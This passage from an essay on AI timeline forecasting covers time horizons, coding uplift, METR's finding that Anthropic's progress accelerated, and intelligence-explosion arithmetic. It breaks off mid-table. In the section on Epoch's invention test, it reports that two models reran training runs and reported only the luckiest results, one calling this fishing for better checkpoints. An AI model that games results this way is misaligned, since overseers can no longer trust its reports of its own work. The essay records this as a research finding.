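The transformer's advantage over the older LSTM design grew with model size. If that advantage grew tenfold between 2018 and 2025, as Byrnes imagines, forecasters would have measured algorithmic progress of nearly 40% a year even with no change to the algorithm after 2018. A new method can therefore look like a series of small improvements, which supports the gradual view. This also means that the steadiness of measured progress came partly from steady growth in computation. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* counts this as weak evidence against projecting past rates of algorithmic progress into the future.

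Reasoning models also changed the trend without replacing the learning method. They made advanced mathematics and long programming tasks possible, and time horizons have grown faster since 2024, but they are still language models with an extra stage of training. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander counts this as one of only two kinks in the history of AI, the other being a change around 2010 in how fast training runs grew.

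Human-level AI might not be far off even if language models can't reach it. Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) lists the main discoveries on the path to today's language models as neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning in 2024. He asks how far back researchers would have to go to find a better path. Critics of language models mostly accept deep learning, so the advance they think is missing may be only as big as the transformer.

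Alexander also expects a new method to start roughly where language models stop and to progress at the same rate. Companies won't gamble on alternatives while scaling still works, and if it stops working, they can try the alternatives in the data centres they already have. This is a good reason to expect only a short delay, but a weaker reason to expect the same rate, since a method that used computation much more efficiently could progress faster from the start.

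### Putting a number on it

Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will probably last about as long again. Under this rule, the chance that the next big advance comes within t years is t / (t + T). The transformer was nine years old when he wrote, so the median wait for something as important is nine years, with a 25% chance of three years or less. A forecaster can also assume a constant rate of r advances a year, which makes the chance 1 − e^(−rt).

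| Assumption | Chance of a new method within four years |
|---|---|
| Lindy's Law, from the transformer | 31% |
| Lindy's Law, from deep learning | 20% |
| Constant rate, two advances in the 16 years since 2010 | 39% |
| Constant rate, two advances in the 59 years since 1967 | 13% |

The two advances are deep learning and the transformer. Starting the count in 2010 inflates the rate, because the first advance came that year, while starting in 1967 lowers it by including decades when few people worked on neural networks. Alexander argues that growth in the number of researchers usually makes up for ideas getting harder to find, and that AI research has grown unusually fast. If that growth doubled the rate, 39% would become 63% and 13% would become 24%. But human-level AI may need two more advances, in which case the 39% falls to 9%.

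The new method also has to arrive before language models are good enough. Suppose language models have an even chance of becoming good enough within four years, which corresponds to a rate s of 0.17 a year. The chance that the new method comes first is then r / (r + s), or 16% to 42% with the constant rates in the table. If there is also a 20% chance that language models never become good enough, the range rises to 33% to 54%.

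But most new methods wouldn't cause the leap that Byrnes describes. None of the four advances since 2010 took AI from unimpressive to superhuman. If we add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, a standard correction for small samples, the next advance has a one in six chance of doing so. Multiplying this by the chances in the table gives a 2% to 7% chance of such a leap within four years. Someone who accepts all of Byrnes's premises would leave out the one in six, though Byrnes guessed in 2025 that the new method was 5 to 25 years away.

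### What would settle it

Byrnes would be wrong if language models did something he says they never will, such as building that billion-dollar company unaided. If they keep failing, that would be weaker evidence that he is right, since AI companies might need more time. Smooth progress in language models is hardly evidence against him, because he expects the new method to look irrelevant until shortly before it overtakes them.

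Researchers can test the individual premises sooner. They could give a new learning method and a transformer the same 100 million words, record the total computation each uses, and repeat the comparison at several sizes. A method that needed far less data and computation, and kept that advantage at larger sizes, would support Byrnes's argument. If the new method saved data only by using more computation, small groups would have much less chance of overtaking the large companies.

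Researchers could run a test closer to human learning by releasing a new game that is not described in any model's training data, then giving people and AI agents the same 50 hours to learn it. Byrnes suggests a harder test for any general learning algorithm, which would get 18 years' worth of videos, books and virtual worlds, followed by 30 hours of driving practice. If the AI could then drive as well as a person, researchers would still need to find out how much computation it had used.

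## What a test score says about transformative capability

Trends can mislead forecasters even if no new learning method overtakes them. Forecasters can get a date from a trend only after deciding which level of capability counts as transformative, and that choice can matter as much as the trend. Nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or what score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would show that it could automate most scientific research.

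Suppose the best AI of November 2026 had a time horizon of 40 hours at 50% success, and therefore about 8 hours at 80%. If the 80% horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a working month (167 hours) in March 2028, a working year (2,000 hours) in spring 2029 and three working years in September 2029. Two forecasters who agree on the trend can give dates 18 months apart if they choose different horizons as the threshold for transformative capability.

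### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

The AI Futures Project has worked on this problem for the Automated Coder, its milestone for automating coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) compared three ways to set the threshold: time horizon, company revenue and coding uplift. Each method estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need, and the group's model then forecasts when the leading company will have that much.

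The time-horizon method relates horizon to effective compute, then estimates how much effective compute would produce the horizon an Automated Coder is assumed to need at 80% success. METR's measurements give this method the best-documented starting point. But the required horizon is a guess, it is uncertain whether any finite horizon would be enough, and the forecast date depends heavily on whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier than the last.

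In April 2026, Kokotajlo lowered his required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, as the AI Futures Project explained at the time. With his doubling time of four months, this cut moves the forecast date for the Automated Coder about six months earlier without any change in the trend.

The revenue method relates the yearly revenue of the leading AI developer to its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points, and the index has been rising by about 15 points a year. The method then requires a guess at how much a company would be earning when it had just built an Automated Coder.

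Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers rather than train models. A company could use an Automated Coder internally for months before selling it. If customers adopt AI as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, revenue will also lag behind capability. Revenue growth was expected to slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year. At fivefold growth, setting the required revenue ten times too high makes the forecast date 17 months too late.

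Lifland and colleagues gave the most weight to coding uplift. They thought they had a much better idea of how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide than of what time horizon it would have.

### Working out the date from uplift

An uplift of 1x means that AI doesn't help at all, so the simplest version of the method subtracts one and assumes that the rest grows exponentially:

months until the Automated Coder = d × log₂((required uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

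In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time (d) of 5 months and a required uplift of 20x. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so uplift would reach 20x in May 2028.

The threshold matters less here than in the other two methods. The group's full model gives a median of 32x for the required uplift, but using 32x instead of 20x delays the date by less than four months. A threshold of 10x would bring it forward by about five months. The present uplift matters more because estimates of it differ so much. This table keeps Kokotajlo's other medians and changes only the present uplift.

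| Uplift in August 2026 | Doublings needed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 2.7 | September 2027 |
| 2x | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 1.2x | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 1.04x | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |

All four values come from evidence the authors discuss. The 4x is the geometric mean of answers to an April 2026 survey of Anthropic staff. The 1.04x and 1.2x come from a METR study of software developers. Kokotajlo chose a figure in between, partly because Greenblatt had privately estimated an uplift of 1.7x for all AI research labour, and the figure for coding alone is presumably higher.

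### Why uplift is hard to measure

Staff surveys probably overstate uplift. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects, using AI tools for some tasks and not for others. The developers believed AI was making them faster, but tasks took 19% longer with it, an uplift of about 0.84x. The formula can't use that number because subtracting one from it leaves a negative amount. The tools of early 2025 were much worse than today's, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed.

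Trials can now understate how much AI speeds up developers. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), some developers kept work out of its later study because they expected AI to speed it up, which removes the tasks where AI helps most. Many developers also run several AI agents at once, so timing each task separately can miss much of the gain. For example, a developer who does four one-hour tasks at the same time finishes four times as much work in that hour as one who does a single task.

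The doubling time also depends on surveys. Anthropic's staff reported that uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the part added by AI grew twelvefold, from 0.25x to 3x, and doubled about every two months. This estimate was lengthened to about 3.5 months because the later survey covered an unusually strong model, Claude Mythos Preview. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because he deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

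The paper argues that staff can exaggerate without distorting the doubling time, as long as they don't exaggerate more than before. This holds if they always inflate the part of the uplift above 1x by the same factor. But the earlier figure is so close to 1x that a small error in it changes the doubling time a lot. If the true uplift at the start was 1.5x, the doubling time before any correction would be 2.7 months, and if it was 1.1x, it would be 1.4 months.

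### When three methods agree

With Kokotajlo's parameters, all three methods gave similar dates. He said he had guessed the parameters without first working out the results in his head, and he took the agreement as some reason for more confidence. That is reasonable, but three separate forecasters reaching the same date would be stronger evidence.

All three methods use the same forecast of how quickly effective compute will grow, so if chip production falls short, all three dates will be too early. Kokotajlo also chose the threshold for each method, and his general sense of how close the Automated Coder is could influence every choice. He had lowered the required time horizon after being impressed by one model. The forecasters tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift parameters.

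Small differences in the inputs to the uplift method can together move its forecast by almost two years, even when every input seems reasonable. If a forecaster sets the present uplift at 2.5x, the doubling time at 4 months and the requirement at 15x, the method gives September 2027. With 1.6x, 6 months and 30x, it gives June 2029.

The authors' own forecasts also differed from one another much more than the methods did for Kokotajlo. These are their overall forecasts from August, after each author had adjusted the model's results for things it leaves out:

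| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's median is about six months earlier than the date from the simple uplift calculation, partly because uplift grows faster than exponentially in the full model. Lifland moved his forecast to a later date to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data. Halstead thought the model was overconfident and cut its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

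The forecasts also changed despite the agreement. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, but by November Lifland and colleagues all expected one in 2027. A better test of the three methods would have a different person set the parameters for each, without seeing the others' results.

### Easy checking makes AI look better

A threshold also has to refer to a particular kind of task. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that METR's original tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to check, unlike much of the work people do. An AI's time horizon can be much longer or shorter on other tasks.

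Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (spring 2026) estimates that AI's 50% horizon on software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas is about 20 times its horizon on METR's suite. The author had previously expected a factor of 4. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, the essay puts the horizon at a half to a third of that on METR's suite.

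By these ratios, Claude Opus 4.6, which has a 12-hour horizon on METR's tasks, would have had a horizon of four to six hours on ordinary company work and about six working weeks on easily checked software. If horizons double every four months, that gap equals nearly two years of progress. A forecaster who sets a threshold for ordinary company work but measures progress on easily checked software could be wrong by about that much.

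Easy checking helps AI in two ways. Developers can reward correct answers during training, and an agent can check its own work as it goes. It can write tests for a program, run them, fix whatever fails and repeat for days, so a bad decision wastes time but rarely ruins the project. The Redwood author thinks this second advantage matters more. AI seems to do much worse on tasks where its trainers can easily check the answer but it can't, and only somewhat worse than that where neither can.

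One test of this used two software projects that might each take people 3 to 30 person-years to finish. After an hour or two of written guidance, AI agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. One of the programs equalled or nearly equalled commercial software in some respects, though it had bugs, missing features and low-quality code. The agents also tried to improve something in AI research that people had already optimised well, but they made only a few days' to a little over a week's progress because they were bad at finding ideas and deciding which to pursue.

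The factor of 20 is Cotra's rough judgement, based largely on a few projects that she chose and didn't identify. Her range for the horizon on easily checked tasks ran from a month to several years, and she considered a factor well above 100 plausible. The evidence that the horizon is longer on these tasks is stronger than the evidence for how much longer it is. Cotra also notes that agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months and which nobody would have expected from the agents' measured horizons.

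OpenAI's data suggest a large gap in the other direction. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. On METR's usual curve, a model with a 40-hour horizon should succeed on about 90% of three-hour tasks. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI's agents may have included weaker models and some requests may have been unclear or impossible, but the gap is too large to ignore. Software work can be hard for AI too. The agents completed only a quarter of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model), compared with 79% of checks on training runs.

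### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November 2026 update included tasks that no program can mark reliably. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI. Newsroom America reports that the METR researchers who judged the designs didn't consider any of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The models are improving, however. METR rated the design work of models from a year earlier as "clearly below the bar" and that of newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, as "borderline above the bar". Since none of the designs was useful to METR, a design must be able to clear the bar without being useful.

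METR saw a similar weakness in its other evaluations. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. On a more open-ended research task, the same model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. In the autumn, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1, "on verifiable tasks", but still thought Mythos 5.2 probably couldn't fully automate AI research.

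### Is judgement just behind, or is it a barrier?

One reading is that judgement lags behind other AI skills but is also improving. Todd (2026) makes the best case for this in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*. He argues that people confuse being bad at something with not getting better at it, and that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. One of his examples is a benchmark that compares how models and experts score more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. If the trend since 2023 continues, models will match the experts in the first half of 2028.

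Todd also cites a test of research taste in which a model designs experiments to improve a result, such as another model's performance on a particular task. A model with better taste gets the same improvement with less computation. Scores on this test began rising faster around the start of 2026. Models have also improved on a demanding legal benchmark. In March, GPT-5.4 couldn't complete any of its tasks, and by November GPT-6.2 could complete about 16%.

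Researchers can build these benchmarks only where they can mark the answers. The philosophy benchmark measures agreement with experts, so it can't show whether a model has become better than they are. The taste test covers experiments whose results researchers can measure quickly, but not the choice of a research programme that might take years to produce results. Both are good evidence that AI's judgement is improving, but weaker evidence that it will keep improving where nobody can mark the answers.

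The other reading is that judgement is a barrier present training doesn't remove. Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell success from failure. When developers choose a new research direction, they may not find out for months whether the choice was good, so a model has few results to learn from. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically. It warned that progress might not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check.

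Halstead gives a reason this could hold back even the Automated Coder. If coding requires both technical skill and good judgement, and judgement improves more slowly, further gains in technical skill will help less and less. Growth in uplift would then slow, with no warning in the earlier data.

A third possibility, between these two, is that judgement keeps improving but falls further behind checkable skills. The Redwood author thinks that taste improves mainly through pretraining, in which models learn to predict text, or through practice in the specific field, and that taste in one field doesn't carry over well to others. They also estimate that pretraining progresses two to three times more slowly than AI overall. If so, an improvement that takes 20 months for checkable skills would take 40 to 60 months for judgement. Todd concedes that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative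 writing may be improving more slowly than average, but still expects them to improve quickly.

The change in METR's ratings within a year counts against a complete barrier in judgement. But two ratings are too few to show how fast judgement is improving, and forecasters still have to decide how much judgement each milestone requires. Unlike a Superhuman AI Researcher, an Automated Coder can by definition have poor research taste. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set its research priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. A barrier in judgement would therefore matter more for automating research than for automating coding.

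### Measurements that would decide

METR could repeat its design task with each new generation of models, mixing in designs by people without telling the graders who made which. If judgement is a lagging skill, the share of useful designs should rise steadily. If the share stays flat for several generations while time horizons keep growing, a barrier is more likely. But to tell reliably whether the share has risen from 10% to 20%, graders would need to assess about 200 designs from each model, which would take five weeks of full-time work at an hour per design. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

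AI companies could find out whether training on checkable tasks improves judgement by testing a model before and after training it only on coding and mathematics, with graders who don't know which version they are assessing. A clear improvement would support Todd, who expects training on checkable tasks to help with other tasks. If judgement in a field improved only after training in that field, developers would need a way to mark answers in every important field.

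Researchers could measure how much self-checking helps by giving agents the same large software projects with and without the ability to run tests. If agents succeeded much less often without tests, their long horizons on easily checked software would be a poor guide to how well they do work they can't check.

Better uplift studies would randomize AI access by team instead of by task, and count finished projects over several months. Developers could then use many agents at once without biasing the result, and they couldn't keep the tasks where AI helps most out of the study. Companies probably wouldn't take AI away from a team for that long, but they could give some teams a new model earlier than others and compare their output. They would also have to publish the results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted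 most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers.

A company could test the Automated Coder threshold on a small scale. It would pick two similar projects and, for several months, let AI do all the coding on one, using 5% of that project's computing supply, while human engineers worked on the other without AI. If the AI project progressed at least as fast, and several more pairs gave the same result, forecasters would no longer have to guess the threshold from time horizons, uplift or revenue.

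## Whether AI-assisted research speeds up the trend

Most of the trends that forecasters extend come from years when people did nearly all AI research. If AI takes over a growing share of that work, progress could speed up, and anyone extending the old trend would predict dates that are too late. By late 2026 there was evidence that this had begun at one company, though most of that evidence is secret.

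### When better AI speeds up research

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described what he called an "intelligence explosion". He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far outdid people at all such activities could design a better machine than people could, and that machine could design a better one still. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, describes the usual version, in which AI becomes godlike almost as soon as it passes some threshold.

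The argument leaves out that research may get harder as it goes on. Suppose AI does all the research, using a fixed stock of chips. When developers double their software's efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But the easiest ideas are now gone, so the next doubling takes f times as much research as the last one. The time it takes is then

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × f ÷ 2

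Progress accelerates only if f is below 2. Researchers often state the same condition using r, the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Since r = 1 / log₂ f, progress accelerates if r is above 1. In this table, the first doubling takes six months.

| f | r | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.7 | 2 weeks | 23 months |
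| 2 | 1 | 6 months | 5 years |
| 2.5 | 0.76 | 3.7 years | 17 years |

Ten doublings are about a thousandfold gain. With f at 1.5, the formula would fit infinitely many doublings into 24 months, so it must stop applying at some point.

Researchers also need computation for experiments, and adding AI researchers doesn't add chips. If labour and experiments matter equally, so that research effort is the square root of their product, doubling labour alone multiplies effort by only 1.41. Progress then accelerates only if f is below 1.41. If f is 1.5, the ten doublings would take about six and a half years instead of 23 months.

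Forecasters can estimate f by comparing how fast research effort and efficiency have grown in the past. If effort doubled every year while efficiency tripled, f would be about 1.55. If efficiency grew tenfold, f would be about 1.23. Estimates of algorithmic progress differ by more than the gap between threefold and tenfold growth, so we can't tell from past data which side of the threshold we are on.

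Tom Davidson built this loop into a 2023 forecasting model. In his model, AI automates cognitive tasks a few at a time, and each newly automated task speeds up research on software and chips, which leads to more automation. Tasks that still need people limit the speedup. Davidson defined takeoff as the time between AI being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, and being able to do all of them. His median estimate was about three years.

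In Good's version, little changes until a machine is better than people, whereas in Davidson's, research speeds up for years beforehand. If Davidson is right, outsiders could detect the feedback loop early, provided companies let them look. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic for overlooking the possibility of a large speedup before full automation.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

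The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen employees and saw internal data on test scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

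The estimate that progress was roughly twice as fast as in the baseline period of March 2024 to October 2025, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible, covers only well-specified tasks. The main public evidence for it is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) puts the central estimate at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

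When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's scores used to grow unusually slowly, so part of the acceleration is a return to normal. In that case, Anthropic's figure would be a poor guide to the whole field. Another possible reason is that rivals tuned their models to the tests more than Anthropic did, in which case 1.9 may be closer to the truth.

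Mowshowitz thinks the slope changed. He notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate, but he thinks adding unreleased models rules this out. Adding them also raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its speed. In the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* listed several explanations for Anthropic's sudden gains, including catching up with rivals and an unusually large increase in training computation. Todd doubted that a feedback loop was responsible. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR has since become confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI now causes perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but thought that other factors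 had mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check METR's 80% figure because Anthropic redacted the reasons for it, along with METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR had no decisive evidence on the question, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle the matter, since METR said that much of it "had multiple plausible interpretations".

Anthropic's own figures were close to METR's. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Whether the speedup has reached two matters because a doubling caused by AI is a warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated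 R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from July's models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI must speed up researchers' labour by much more than a factor of two to double the rate of overall progress. Overall progress comes from better algorithms and larger training runs, and researchers mostly improve the algorithms. If training runs grow no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Improving algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.

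The growth rates that Epoch AI measured, 3.6x a year for training computation and 3x for algorithms, give a labour speedup of about ten, just above her range. Together they make 10.8x a year, and doubling that pace means growth of 10.8 squared, or about 117x a year. If training computation still grew 3.6x, algorithms would have to improve 32x a year, which is 3.2 times the old pace on a logarithmic scale. Squaring 3.2 gives the speedup of about ten.

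Cotra also ends up near ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. She notes that Anthropic's staff reported a speedup of about 12x in October, but this is weak support for her estimate. The reports came from informal Slack polls, and METR gave them little weight because staff had put little thought into their answers.

How much a gain in labour productivity speeds up research progress is disputed. In the spring, Anthropic saw an uplift of about 4x and estimated that doubling its progress would take roughly ten times that. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a 40x speedup in labour would do much more than double progress. If Anthropic was right, even the 12x uplift from the polls couldn't have produced the acceleration METR attributes to AI.

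AI can make a job ten times as fast only if the work left to people takes no more than a tenth of the time the whole job used to take. That work would include choosing which ideas to test and checking what the AI reports.

### Moving the forecasts to 2027

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher to 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They did so mainly because of the 1.7x speedup they inferred from METR's figures, though they used several methods to estimate the date.

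| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing uplift from each extra point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7x speedup | February 2027 |

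A simplified model of Davidson's also gave 2027, but only by assuming that software improvements alone can sustain an explosion. The group gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would surpass top human experts at virtually everything before 2028.

Most of these methods rely on data from the same company, so they are less independent than they look. The February date is the most doubtful. Even with the most aggressive settings, fewer than 4% of the model's runs had reached such a speedup by November, so the group was relying on a small and unusual subset. That is sensible if the model was sound and its settings were off, but if its structure is wrong, the fast runs are no better a guide to 2027 than the runs the group discarded. The group called its search for the error highly preliminary, and it got later dates when it also required the speedup to have been only 1.2x in May.

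A surprising measurement is also more likely to be wrong than an expected one. Suppose a forecaster had given a speedup of this size a 4% chance, and METR's findings were ten times as likely if the speedup was real as if it wasn't. The forecaster should then raise that probability to about 29%. The group never fully trusted its model, so its members could reasonably end up higher. But METR's report alone doesn't justify going from under 4% to near certainty.

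The data on automation can also support quite different dates. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. The share would reach 90% around February 2027 if it follows an S-shaped curve through those two points, or about the end of November 2027 if it rises in a straight line. Neither projection accounts for the possibility that the last tasks are the hardest. As of October, according to METR, AI had not carried out any major, high-impact part of model training on its own.

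### A test of invention

Epoch AI tested whether AI could do a research project from start to finish (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave two models 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training. Their results were judged against SDPO, a recent method developed by humans in which a model teaches itself from its mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or could use the internet.

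GPT-5.6 Sol got 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower and seems to be copied from earlier work. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models reran nearly identical training runs and reported the luckiest results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model that happened to score well. Newer models that had probably learned about SDPO in training did better but still fell short of the original paper's results, so the models evidently had trouble carrying out an idea as well as finding one.

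*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar result from two case studies in which agents worked on the main questions of unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected the results.

Patel expects AI research to follow the same path as mathematics, because companies can measure whether a change to training helps. This is one of the best arguments for a fast takeoff. One critic replied that most of the work is choosing a measure that AI can't cheat on. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts new text or how fast it learns an unfamiliar game. But Epoch's result is a problem for this argument, because the task came with a clear measure and the models still failed and cheated.

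The test is also limited because it covers only one invention, and because Epoch chose a human idea that had already worked, whereas most ideas researchers try don't. A fairer comparison would give human researchers the same chips and have them start from scratch too. Owen and Bye also found that recent models did far better than models from a year earlier would have.

Epoch's result and METR's can both be right. Epoch measured what AI can do without people, while METR measured how fast people progress with AI's help, using newer models than the first two Epoch tested. But a tenfold speedup in labour is hard to reconcile with Epoch's result. If people still have to find the ideas and check every result for cheating, it's difficult to see how that work could have taken only a tenth of their time.

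### Erdil's case for later dates

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that AI is improving quickly but doubts that it will set off an explosion. In a November discussion with Kokotajlo, hosted by Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil said they differed mainly over the "software-only singularity", in which better AI keeps finding better uses for a fixed stock of chips and data until it has improved by many orders of magnitude. He gave this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years because he thought the evidence didn't justify a higher number. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040.

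In terms of the simple model, Erdil doubts that f will stay low enough for long enough. METR's report suggests that AI is raising research effort, which Erdil could accept, but it does little to settle this doubt because the published part doesn't measure how quickly ideas are getting harder to find or how much experiments hold researchers back. METR saw no obvious bottleneck for the next year, but an explosion requires the loop to continue through many doublings.

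Erdil's own record is a reason for some caution about his 2040 forecast. In an interview that Patel published in 2025, he and the economist Tamay Besiroglu expected artificial general intelligence to take another three decades. If artificial general intelligence means roughly the same as full automation, his date moved about fifteen years closer in under two years. A single move is weak evidence, but repeated moves in the same direction would suggest that he is adjusting too slowly.

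### Should anyone extend one fast year?

AI progress has accelerated in a similar way once before. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of its four measures, apparently because of reasoning models. METR's baseline starts at about that time, so the "historical rate" already includes that acceleration. Progress moved to a faster rate but did not keep accelerating year after year.

If AI progress is running at twice its old rate, a forecaster can extend the trend in three obvious ways. Over the next two years, a return to the old rate would bring two years' worth of progress, measured at that rate. Staying at 2x would bring four, and a rate that grows continuously, doubling every year, would bring nearly nine. After only one year, the last two forecasts would differ by less than a year's worth of progress, at 2 and 2.9.

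Progress could slow to its old rate even if AI remained as useful to researchers as it is now. Suppose AI makes labour ten times as productive and then stops improving research. Research effort rises by the square root of ten, about 3.2x. With f at 1.5, ideas become 3.2 times as hard to find after 2.8 extra doublings of efficiency, and progress is then back at its old rate. By that point the company's efficiency has risen about sevenfold, which is less than two years of progress at 3x a year. Progress can stay at the 2x rate only if AI keeps getting better at research.

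That will probably happen over the next year, since models are still improving quickly and companies are giving them more of the work. A rate between 1.4x (all developers) and 1.9x (Anthropic) is therefore a better forecast for 2027 than the old trend. We have much less reason to assume that the rate itself will keep doubling. Whether it does depends on f, and a single year of faster progress is compatible with values of f on either side of the threshold.

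### What to watch in 2027

The simplest test would be for METR to repeat its study at Anthropic in late 2027 with the same measure and baseline. A rate of 4x would be strong evidence that gains are compounding, and 1.2x would suggest a temporary boost. If the rate was 2x again, Cotra's reasoning implies that AI's help had grown, but only about as fast as ideas had become harder to find. Other leading companies also use AI for research, so if AI is the main cause, the estimate for all developers should rise from 1.4 towards Anthropic's figure.

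Epoch AI could repeat its invention test with papers too recent for any model to have seen. If AI matched the human gain on several of them with honest write-ups, it would be much harder to argue that AI only helps with the engineering. Epoch has also listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated how far AI automates each, from 0 to 5. The lowest-rated tasks matter most, because a few of them can hold up research for a long time even as the average rises.

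Erdil predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If he is right, that wouldn't favour his view over Kokotajlo's, because Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. A Superhuman AI Researcher by then would strongly favour Kokotajlo's view. Its absence would be weaker evidence against him, because he thinks 2028 and 2029 are also possible. It wouldn't count against him at all if governments or companies had deliberately slowed development.

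An AI company could measure the condition by giving an automated research system a fixed number of chips and asking it to halve the computation needed to train a small model to a given standard, then halve it again. Recording how much work each halving took would give an estimate of f. Repeating the exercise with twice as many agents but no extra chips for experiments would show how much the shortage of experiments slows them down.

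## Weighing several anchors, and how mixed forecasts have scored

Most forecasters combine several anchors. They extend a trend, then move the date earlier or later based on their beliefs about evolution, earlier technologies or a feedback loop in AI research. They usually do this intuitively. Writing down the weights and probabilities makes mistakes easier to find, and forecasters have now made enough scored predictions about AI to show where mistakes tend to occur.

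### Steinhardt's weights

In his 2022 essay series, Steinhardt listed the weight he gave each anchor when thinking about future AI systems. The last column shows each weight as a share of the total.

| Anchor | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|
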